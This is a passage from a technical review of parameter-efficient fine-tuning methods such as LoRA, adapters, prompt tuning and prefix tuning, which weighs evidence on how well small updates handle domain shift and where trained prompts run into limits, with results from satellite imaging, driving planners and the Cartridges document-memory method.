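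That may explain a result on a larger model, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet. On handwritten characters, full fine-tuning scored 74.7%, normalization tuning 73.4%, deep prompts 66.8% and LoRA 63.0%. LoRA trained more than ten times as many parameters as normalization tuning, so its low score wasn't due to having too few. Its updates may have covered too few directions, or 40 training steps may not have been enough. On the smaller model, LoRA beat full fine-tuning on the same characters, so the images alone don't determine which method works.

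The choice of layers also mattered. Basu and colleagues tuned the normalization parameters in only two layers, the last and one other. For images like ImageNet's, pairing the last layer with another late one worked better. For traffic signs, sketches and handwritten characters, leaving out the early layers lowered scores by about 10 points. Early layers respond to simple local patterns, which is where drawings differ most from photographs.

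All these tasks had very little data, so full fine-tuning may have overfitted. The results show that a small update can handle a large shift, but they are weaker evidence about what full fine-tuning would gain with more examples.

### Continuing pretraining on satellite images

Khanna, Irgau and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLoRA*, had hundreds of thousands of satellite images to work with. They argue that LoRA's low-rank assumption holds when the new images resemble the pretraining images, but often breaks for a shift as large as that from natural photographs to multispectral satellite data. Their remedy is to extend pretraining before teaching the model any labels:

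1. Start with a vision transformer pretrained on natural images. Theirs has 303 million weights in 24 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer.
2. Unfreeze one or two blocks completely, usually including the last. In the other blocks, add LoRA to two of the attention matrices, and unfreeze the normalization layers throughout.
3. Continue the original self-supervised training on unlabelled images from the new domain.
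4. Merge these changes into the weights, then train a new rank-8 LoRA adapter on labelled images.

The final weights are therefore a sum of three parts:

W = W_pretrained + Δ_domain + Δ_task

Self-supervised training methods such as MAE and DINOv2 need no labels. MAE trains a model to reconstruct an image from a quarter of its square patches. DINOv2 trains a model to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself that receives different crops of the same image.

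The main test uses colour satellite images in 62 categories. SatMAE is an earlier model pretrained from scratch on such images. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that divides the rank unevenly among the matrices.

| Method | Trained without labels | Trained with labels | GPU hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatMAE, full fine-tuning | 303.3 million | 303.3 million | 1,570 | 77.8% |
| SatMAE, LoRA | 303.3 million | 0.8 million | 1,180 | 76.1% |
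| DINOv2, LoRA | – | 0.8 million | 220 | 78.1% |
| DINOv2, AdaLoRA | – | 1.2 million | 220 | 78.9% |
| DINOv2, ExPLoRA, then LoRA | 18.7 million | 0.8 million | 320 | 79.3% |

ExPLoRA scored highest, but plain LoRA had already beaten SatMAE, which was pretrained entirely on satellite images. The results therefore show little sign of a low-rank bottleneck on colour satellite images. Part of ExPLoRA's lead over SatMAE comes from starting with DINOv2. When ExPLoRA started with MAE, which is closer to SatMAE's own method, it scored 76.6%, compared with 76.2% for plain LoRA.

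The extra pretraining made a much larger difference when Khanna and colleagues froze the model and trained only a linear classifier on its features. DINOv2 scored 69.0% and ExPLoRA 77.5%. Most of that advantage disappears when LoRA adapts the model on labelled data, so a small update trained on labels evidently makes many of the same improvements.

They also used this test to compare ways of allocating trained parameters. Rank-256 LoRA with no unfrozen block reached 75.5% with 25.9 million trained parameters, and two unfrozen blocks without LoRA reached 76.0% with 25.3 million. One unfrozen block plus rank-64 LoRA reached 77.5% with only 18.7 million. This suggests that adapting to the new domain requires unrestricted changes to a few blocks and only small corrections elsewhere.

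Other results in the comparison probably reflect training settings. Rank-128 LoRA on all the matrices scored 55.0%, well below the original model's 69.0%. Too little capacity can't explain the drop, because an adapter that learned nothing would have matched the original model. The same architecture trained from scratch scored 54.3% after 1,200 GPU hours, and Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that it may need far more computing time.

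The most useful comparison would have been to continue DINOv2's pretraining on these images with every weight unfrozen. Nobody did this, so we can't tell from the experiment whether restricting the update made the results worse.

### Light outside the visible range

The stronger evidence for a low-rank bottleneck comes from images with 13 bands of light, including infrared. The pretrained model's input layer accepts only red, green and blue, so Khanna and colleagues had to replace it.

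SatMAE, fully pretrained and fine-tuned on these images, scored 61.5%. Full fine-tuning of the natural-image MAE model scored 51.6%, and plain LoRA scored lower. ExPLoRA scored about 8 points higher than full fine-tuning while training 29.7 million parameters during the extra pretraining and 0.8 million afterwards. Extra pretraining with four unfrozen blocks and no LoRA didn't help, even though it trained 51.5 million parameters.

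These results show that a small update can close most of a very large gap, but they don't show that low rank caused the remaining gap. Full fine-tuning has no rank limit, and it still finished 10 points behind SatMAE. It lacked the self-supervised stage. A label that picks one of 62 categories carries at most 6 bits, while reconstructing an image gives the model something to learn from every missing square. The labels may have provided too little information to build features for unfamiliar bands.

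Plain LoRA may also have been handicapped by an untrained input layer. Khanna and colleagues list 0.8 million parameters for it, and its rank-8 matrices alone account for 786,432, which leaves no room for the new input layer. If that layer kept its random starting values, LoRA had to work with images already distorted by random weights, and we can infer little about rank from its score.

An earlier study suggests the same about self-supervision. In *Parameter Efficient Self-Supervised Geospatial Domain Adaptation*, Scheibenreif et al. (2024) trained only 1% to 2% of the parameters and outperformed full fine-tuning on remote-sensing data. Their method raised a linear classifier's accuracy by 4 to 6 points across eight datasets.

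### Where bottleneck adapters fall short

Khazem (2026), in *AdapterTune*, tested bottleneck adapters with far more training than the few-shot study used. He took three vision transformers, with 5, 22 and 86 million weights, added an adapter after every block, and trained for 50 passes over each dataset. The adapters had rank 16, which here means the bottleneck's width. On five main datasets, they beat full fine-tuning in 10 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, though one of those 10 wins was practically a tie.

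Many of those wins are suspect because both methods used the same learning rate, 0.001. With the largest model, full fine-tuning scored 86.6% on pet breeds, while training only the classifier scored 93.3%. Full fine-tuning evidently damaged good features, and a lower learning rate might have prevented that damage. Khazem instead credits the adapters with preventing overfitting.

The adapters' losses to full fine-tuning are more informative, since better tuning of the full model would only widen them. These results are for the smallest model, whose vectors have 192 numbers. The last column gives the adapters' improvement over the classifier alone as a share of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

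| Dataset | Classifier only | Adapters | Full | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 44.5% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Everyday objects, 10 classes | 87.7% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 87% |
| Aircraft | 37.6% | 65.7% | 72.5% | 81% |
| Food | 66.0% | 80.6% | 85.1% | 76% |

Adapters trailed full fine-tuning by 1.9 points on house numbers and by 4.6 on food. Khazem attributes both gaps to large domain shifts that require rewriting features instead of recombining them. But the food and aircraft images are ordinary photographs, and the adapters trailed by more on them than on cropped digits, where the original features were nearly useless. Food has 101 classes and house numbers have 10, so the number of distinctions to learn may matter more than how strange the images look. However, house-number scores are close to the maximum, which limits the gap in points, and the adapters still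 made about two thirds more errors there than full fine-tuning did.

### Large shifts and high-dimensional shifts

Khazem's theorem helps to separate two properties that the phrase "large shift" runs together. Suppose full fine-tuning would change a layer's output from h to h + Δh, where Δ is a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and h has length at most B. The best adapter of rank r then leaves an average squared error of at most

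B² × (σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …)

A shift with a single singular value of 10 is as large as one with 100 singular values of 1, measured by the sum of their squares. A rank-1 adapter can correct all of the first shift, but a rank-16 adapter leaves 84% of the second by the same measure. A shift is high-dimensional when many independent directions matter, whatever its total size.

The theorem adds a second error term that grows with rank and shrinks with more data, much like Arunan's result for LoRA. It also predicts diminishing returns from raising the rank. For example, if the i-th singular value is proportional to 1/i, quadrupling the rank only halves the remaining error. Khazem's main rank test provides little evidence on this prediction, because accuracy rose only from 97.6% to 97.9% between ranks 8 and 64.

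The theorem is a plausible but untested explanation of the food and house-number results. Khazem didn't measure the singular values of the changes that full fine-tuning made, so the only evidence that a shift is high-dimensional is that the adapter fell short, which is the result the theorem is meant to explain. The theorem also treats each layer separately and assumes the change is linear.

His account of model width also doesn't fit the results on larger models. He points out that rank 16 covers only 8% of the smallest model's 192 dimensions. But it covers just 4% of the middle model's 384, and the gaps there shrank to 1.2 points on house numbers and 1.4 on food. It covers 2% of the largest model's dimensions, and there adapters tied with full fine-tuning on house numbers and beat it on food. Larger models probably start with richer features, so they need fewer new ones for the same images.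 The high learning rate may also have hurt full fine-tuning more on the larger models.

Medical images can look very different from the pretraining images yet require little adaptation. Khanna and colleagues tested DINOv2, which was pretrained on natural images, on detecting cancer in microscope images of tissue. A linear classifier on the frozen features reached 93.3% accuracy, and ExPLoRA raised this only to 94.4%, because the features already separated the two classes well. Unfamiliar-looking images require substantial adaptation only if the task depends on distinctions that the features have lost or never made.

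### A driving planner in a new city

In *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the shift in their experiments lies in few directions. They fine-tuned models that take camera images and a text instruction and predict a car's path over the next three seconds. A planner fine-tuned on Boston made much larger errors in Singapore. This is mainly test shift, since the difference is between the fine-tuning city and the test city.

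To locate the problem, they matched 100 Singapore scenes with Boston scenes that had similar traffic. They ran the model on a Singapore scene, replaced its internal vectors at one layer with those from the matching Boston scene, and measured how far the predicted path moved. They did this separately for the positions holding image squares and those holding text. In two of the three models, the image positions mattered most in the first few layers, the text positions mattered most in the middle layers, and the last layers hardly mattered.

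Their repair applies LoRA to the attention matrices in the early layers to make the average image vectors from the two cities statistically similar. In the middle layers, it trains rank-16 LoRA on every matrix using the driving task, and it keeps the last layers frozen. Cui and colleagues argue that rank 16 is enough in the middle layers because the cities differ there along a few quantities, such as the car's speed and its distance from the car in front, but they describe the image shift as high-dimensional.

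I find the argument reasonable but the evidence for it weak. Cui and colleagues didn't count the directions in which the vectors differed, try other ranks, or compare their results with full fine-tuning. The middle-layer adapters learned only from Boston's recorded paths, so they had no direct way to learn what was different about Singapore. Although Cui and colleagues call the image shift high-dimensional, they corrected it with low-rank adapters too.

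The repair also left most of the problem in place. For one model, it reduced the average error from 4.51 to 4.25 metres in Singapore and from 1.96 to 1.10 metres in Boston, so the gap between the cities grew. The method did slightly better than LoRA applied to every layer while training half as many parameters. This supports choosing layers carefully, but it doesn't establish that a rank-16 correction is enough to correct the shift.

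### Predicting the rank before training

In a low-dimensional shift, the model already has most of the features it needs and has to change how it uses them in a few consistent ways. House numbers are probably close to this, since the adapters recovered most of the lost accuracy and the model only has to distinguish ten digits. Distinguishing many similar classes is more likely to require many separate changes. The dimension of a shift depends on both the model and the task, so the images alone are not enough to determine it.

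Measuring the accuracy of a classifier on frozen features takes little compute, but it mainly shows how much the features lack. The accuracy was much lower for house numbers than for food, yet the adapters recovered a larger share of the improvement on house numbers.

Other measurements made before adaptation can help decide where to put an update. Cui and colleagues' diagnosis, which took about 40 minutes on one GPU, identified the same layers on two pairs of cities, or layers off by at most one. When they swapped the two cities, though, one model's layers agreed in only 20 of 28 cases. Khanna and colleagues suggest choosing which block to unfreeze by how much each block's output vectors vary. *Beyond Low-Rank Tuning* uses the pretrained model to set a separate rank for each layer, with higher ranks for layers whose features generalize less well.

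None of these measures the singular values in the theorem, which depend on the fully fine-tuned model that the user is trying to avoid training. Khazem concedes that finding the right rank still takes a series of trial runs. In practice, a user can instead train at a low and a high rank on a sample of the data, with a suitable learning rate for each. If the higher rank does clearly better, the shift probably needs more directions than the lower rank provides. If it doesn't, a full fine-tuning run on the same sample can still show whether the shift needs changes that neither rank can make.

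## Trained prompts and prefixes: steering a model whose weights do not change

Training a prompt changes none of the model's weights, so it is the strictest test of whether a small update can supply something that pretraining did not. In the few-shot image experiments, trained prompts did well on familiar photographs but worse than other small updates on aircraft and handwritten characters. Several theoretical results suggest that a prompt can select or combine abilities the model already has, but usually can't create a new one. A prompt can still supply new content for the model to use, and a long enough trained prefix can hold a whole book.

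### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe an ideal pretrained model as a predictor that doesn't know which task it faces. In pretraining it sees sequences from many sources, without labels. The best strategy is to keep a weight for every possible task and update the weights by Bayes' rule:

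weight after the prompt ∝ weight before × probability of the prompt under that task

The predictor then averages the tasks' predictions using these weights. A prompt changes only the weights. It can make one pretraining task almost certain, but a task that starts with zero weight stays at zero.

Their test case is a predictor pretrained on coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After k heads in n flips, the ideal prediction for heads is

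(k + 1)/(n + 2)

Suppose the target is a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After a prompt of one head and seven tails, the predicted probability of heads is 2/10, which is correct, but three heads in a row would then raise it to 5/13, or 38%. After a prompt of 19 heads and 79 tails, the prediction is again 20%, and three heads raise it only to 22%. Longer prompts of this kind bring the predictor closer to the target.

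Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, and keeps flipping it. Pretraining covered both coins, but no prompt produces the right predictor for this mixture. That predictor starts at 50%, and one head makes the 80% coin four times as likely as the other, which raises the prediction to 68%. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails also gives 50%, but only because it is evidence that the coin is fair. After ten heads and ten tails, one more head raises the prediction only to 12/23, or 52%. With no prompt, the model reacts quickly enough at first, but after ten heads it predicts 92%, although neither coin exceeds 80%. Prompts fail because k heads in n flips give a coin with heads probability θ a weight proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which has a single peak at k/n, and the mixture needs peaks at both 20% and 80%.

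Prompting can fail completely on a task outside the pretraining distribution. If heads and tails strictly alternate, no coin bias accounts for the pattern, and the model's prediction stays near 50% however long the prompt is.

These limits depend on what pretraining covered. If it had included only two coins, a balanced prompt would leave both possible. Genewein and colleagues also construct a predictor that can reach any mixture of coins because it treats the prompt as a program describing the target mixture. They call this construction artificial, but large language models may come fairly close to it, since their pretraining text is full of descriptions followed by matching examples. A sentence saying that there are two coins could steer such a model to that mixture even if no sequence of flips can. It's also hard to say which tasks are new to a large language model, because nobody knows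 the full range of tasks in its pretraining data.

### Coin flips in trained and untrained networks

Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. They pretrained both on sequences of 100 flips from random coins, then tuned them on sequences of 50 flips from the target.

Six trained vectors were enough to make either network predict the single 20% coin as well as possible. No prompt of six actual flips could do this, because the closest the ideal predictor can get to 20% after six flips is 25%. On the two-coin mixture, trained vectors improved the predictions but didn't reach the best possible score, even with 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning reached that score on both networks, and so did rank-4 LoRA on the transformer. The Bayesian account doesn't strictly cover trained vectors, which can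 take values that no token has, but its prediction held.

This explanation does not account for the results from untrained networks. A transformer with random weights has no pretraining tasks to choose from, yet six trained vectors brought its predictions close to the best possible on both the mixture and random coins. The predictions got much worse beyond the 50 flips used in tuning, and the same method barely helped an untrained LSTM. Trained vectors can evidently use computations that a transformer has by chance.

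This set-up gives trained vectors an unusual advantage, because each vector contains 128 numbers while a token can only be heads or tails. Large language models, by contrast, have far more possible tokens than numbers per vector. On language tasks, untrained models seem to give trained vectors much less to exploit. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a trained prefix on a randomly initialized GPT-2 barely beat always guessing the most common label.

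### Two examples that no prompt can fit

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves a stricter limit for a one-layer transformer. It constructs a dataset of two examples that no trained prompt of any length can fit. The inputs, [x₁, x₀] and [x₂, x₀], end in the same token, but the model has to give a different output at that token in each.

At x₀, the attention layer's output with a prompt is a weighted average of its original output and a vector p from the prompt. This vector depends only on x₀ and the prompt, so it is the same in both examples. Write c₁ and c₂ for the original outputs and g₁ and g₂ for the outputs the layer has to produce. The prompt must satisfy

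λ₁c₁ + (1 − λ₁)p = g₁

λ₂c₂ + (1 − λ₂)p = g₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that

c₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) and g₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0)

c₂ = (0, 0, 0, 1) and g₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0)

The first equation requires the first entry of p to be positive, and the second requires it to be zero. A longer prompt doesn't help, because it still produces one p for both examples.

The theorem assumes that the attention matrices have full rank, that the layer's outputs before the feed-forward step differ between examples, and that the feed-forward step can produce the required outputs. The vectors must also have enough dimensions to create the conflict, and four are enough if each feed-forward output comes from only one input.

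In experiments with ten-dimensional vectors, the error from prompt tuning stopped falling once the prompt reached a certain length. Fine-tuning the feed-forward layer and applying rank-2 LoRA to it each fitted both examples almost perfectly. Changing that layer's weights can affect the two examples differently because the vectors that reach it already differ.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2025) later showed that, even without these assumptions, prompts can make a one-layer transformer produce only a small fraction of the possible pairs of outputs for two given inputs.

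The results are much weaker for deep models. Wang and colleagues' theorem for several layers assumes that every attention and feed-forward block shrinks the differences between its inputs. Under that assumption, different inputs always lead to different outputs, so a prompt can't teach the model to give two inputs the same answer. Larger prompt vectors can break the assumption, and when Wang and colleagues tuned a prompt on LLaMA 7B, its vectors grew until the loss leveled off.

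The parameter counts of prompt tuning and LoRA don't show that LoRA memorizes more efficiently. For some sets of n examples, prompt tuning needs at least n trained vectors, or nd parameters if each vector has d entries. LoRA can fit n examples with a number of parameters that is also proportional to nd.

### What a prefix does to attention

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, show what a prefix can't change within an attention layer. Suppose a token divides its attention among three input tokens as 60%, 30% and 10%. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the shares become 30%, 15% and 5%. The ratio between them is still 6:3:1, and no prefix can change it in that layer. For a prefix of one vector, the layer's output becomes

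a·v + (1 − a)·t

where t is the original output, v is the prefix's value vector and a is its share of the attention. The input affects how strongly the prefix acts but not the direction of v. Full fine-tuning can change the ratios, because it changes the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers that work with sequences of ten digits. They pretrained one model only to sort in ascending order, and others on a mixture of four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to every number, and adding 2. In the last row of the table, the model has to replace each number with the number of times it appears.

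| Pretraining | Target | Trained prefix | Weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort | Descending sort | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| Four tasks | Each of the four | 90–98% | – |
| Four tasks | Ascending sort, then add 1 | 93% | – |
| Four tasks | Counting | 0% | 92% (rank-1 LoRA) |

The prefix worked when the model had already learned the task, or the two steps that make it up. It failed at descending sort when the model had been pretrained only on ascending sort, because the model still attended to the smallest numbers first. In the counting test, the prefix and LoRA had the same number of trained parameters, so the prefix didn't fail for lack of parameters.

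In the counting test, LoRA changed only the feed-forward layers, so like the prefix, it had no direct effect on the attention matrices. Control over attention therefore can't fully explain the result. LoRA more likely succeeded because a feed-forward update transforms different inputs in different ways, while a prefix can only add fixed vectors in varying amounts.

The fixed ratios also apply only within one layer, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out. A prefix in a lower layer changes the vectors that reach higher layers, which may then attend to different tokens. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) measured large changes in attention when it applied prefixes to language models, but the tuned models still performed badly. It concludes that fixed attention isn't why prefix tuning performs poorly.

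Prefix tuning may sometimes fail because training doesn't find a good prefix. Petrov and colleagues suggest that each prefix vector has two competing functions, attracting attention and pushing the output in a useful direction. *Revisiting Prefix-Tuning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found that prefixes work better when training generates the keys and values from shared parameters. The first version of Petrov and colleagues' paper concluded that prefix tuning "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". The published version weakened this to "may not be able to", which fits the evidence better.

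### Transformers built for prompting

Other theorems seem to contradict this by proving that prompts are universal. Wang and colleagues themselves prove that, for any level of accuracy, there is a transformer that can approximate any function with a suitable prompt, provided the function changes no more steeply than a given limit.

The proof builds the functions into the transformer and uses the prompt as an index to select one, much as the prompt selects a task in the Bayesian account. It divides inputs and outputs into a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions, and assigns a prompt to each. Even two input numbers and two output numbers, rounded down to the nearest tenth, give 100¹⁰⁰ possible functions.

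Petrov and colleagues later proved that transformers with a single attention head and suitable weights can also be universal. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) notes that this is a proof by construction, so it doesn't show that training could find the right prefix. Such constructions can also be impractical. Meyer and colleagues calculate that one would need a prompt longer than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorize two short examples.

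Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a one-layer transformer with random weights can almost always approximate any reasonably smooth function, given the right prompt. Each prompt vector stores one point of the function, and attention averages the values stored for nearby points. The result may help explain why trained vectors worked on Genewein and colleagues' untrained transformer.

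This method is a lookup table with interpolation, so it needs many prompt vectors when inputs vary in many ways. Halving the error bound takes about three times as many prompt vectors for a smooth function of one variable, and about 64 times as many for a smooth function of ten.

### A book in a prefix

A lookup table is useful when the new knowledge consists of facts in a document. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained prefixes that store documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens.

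When a model reads a document in its prompt, every layer stores a key and a value for each token. Later tokens compare themselves with the keys and draw on the values that match best. For a long document, these keys and values can take up many gigabytes. A cartridge replaces them with a much smaller trained set, while all of the model's weights stay frozen. Training works as follows:

1. Start with the keys and values of the document's first tokens.
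2. Split the document into short pieces, and have the model write questions and answers about each piece.
3. Train the cartridge so that the model's predictions without the text match its predictions with the relevant piece in the prompt.

Averaged across the tests, cartridges matched the results of putting the text in the prompt while using 38.6 times less memory. The tests included medical records, research papers and translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. For Kalamang, the model's only source was a 484,000-token textbook, which exceeded its 128,000-token limit. The cartridge scored 11 points higher on chrF, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, than the model did with as much of the textbook as fit in the prompt. The cartridge also matched the results from a shorter version that people had edited for the task.

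The form of the training text mattered, as it did for documents stored with LoRA. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cartridge to predict the document itself, it memorized the text almost perfectly but did badly on other kinds of questions. The starting values mattered too, since cartridges that started from random numbers scored 29.9% on the medical questions, compared with 55.3% for those that started from the document's first tokens. A prefix that fails with one training method may therefore work with another.

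Cartridges are large for trained prompts. A 0.6-gigabyte cartridge contains about 300 million parameters, roughly 15,000 times as many as Lester and colleagues' five-vector T5 prompt. Tan and colleagues found that trained prompts stored only 0.19 bits per parameter, even after long training. At that rate, the cartridge would hold 57 million bits, while the Kalamang textbook probably contains no more than about 2 million.

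At about this size, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that a cartridge scored 4.5 points higher than LoRA on Kalamang. On MMLU, which tests unrelated knowledge, the model's score fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the LoRA update grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, but only to 54.3% with cartridges of up to 0.96 gigabytes. LoRA is sensitive to its learning rate, so a better one might narrow these gaps. *Cartridges++* (2026) found that cartridges can also substantially degrade answers to questions unrelated to the document. Including a small share of unrelated questions in training prevented this, and so did using the cartridge only when a question needed it.

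### Looking things up and computing

Cartridges are consistent with the limits on prompts because the model learned in pretraining to match a question to a relevant passage and use its contents. The cartridge supplies new keys and values for that existing process. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025) supports this interpretation by describing the trained keys as routers that direct a question to the right values.

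Petrov and colleagues' limit on the prefix's direction also matters less here. A single vector can push a layer's output in only one direction, but a prefix of thousands of vectors offers many, and the question determines which ones receive attention. The prefix still can't change the relative attention among the words of the question, but looking up a fact doesn't require that. Petrov and colleagues recognized that a prefix can be as good as full fine-tuning if it works as a lookup table. They wrote that transformers don't behave like this in practice, but cartridges show that they can for documents.

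A table of stored answers is a poor substitute for a computation that has to work on new inputs. There are more than a billion sequences of ten digits from 0 to 7, so a prefix can't store the sorted version of each. The model has to carry out a sorting procedure, and the prefix can't select one that the model lacks. A prefix could hold written instructions for sorting, but the model could follow them only if it could already perform the individual steps. Storage is also limited. Meyer and colleagues prove that the number of examples a transformer can memorize from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and eventually stops growing.

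The Kalamang result lies between these cases. The vocabulary and grammar were almost certainly new to the model, but it could already consult a reference work and write English. Petrov and colleagues predicted that even many examples in a prompt wouldn't enable a model to translate into a language it had never seen. The cartridge test doesn't refute this, because it tested translation from Kalamang into English. Testing translation into Kalamang would show whether a prefix can also enable a model to write in an unfamiliar language.

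### Why robustness to test shift is a different matter

Prompt tuning has done well on unfamiliar test sets, though this may not show that trained prompts handle new material well. Lester and colleagues also trained T5 to recognize paraphrases in one dataset and tested it on another. After training on pairs of questions from the website Quora, the prompt-tuned model was right on 76.3% of sentence pairs from news articles, compared with 73.1% for full fine-tuning. When the models were trained on the news pairs and tested on the Quora pairs, the two methods were practically equal, at 75.4% for prompt tuning and 74.9% for full fine-tuning.

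Like the question-answering tests, this one involves only test shift, since T5 had probably seen both kinds of text in pretraining. To study pretraining shift, researchers would have to train and test both methods on a single kind of material that was new to the model.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to this, and trained prompts did badly in it. In pretraining, T5 learned to fill gaps in text, beginning every answer with a special marker. Its pretraining never included complete natural text as input or output. Lester and colleagues expected full fine-tuning to override this pretrained behavior easily but thought a prompt would have difficulty doing so, because it can't change the weights that produce the output. With the original T5, prompt tuning worked well on only two of five model sizes. On many tasks, the three middle sizes never learned to produce a valid answer and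 scored 0%.

Lester and colleagues first trained all of T5's weights to continue ordinary text, for a tenth as many steps as the original pretraining. Prompt tuning then worked reliably at every model size. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, did well even without this extra training.
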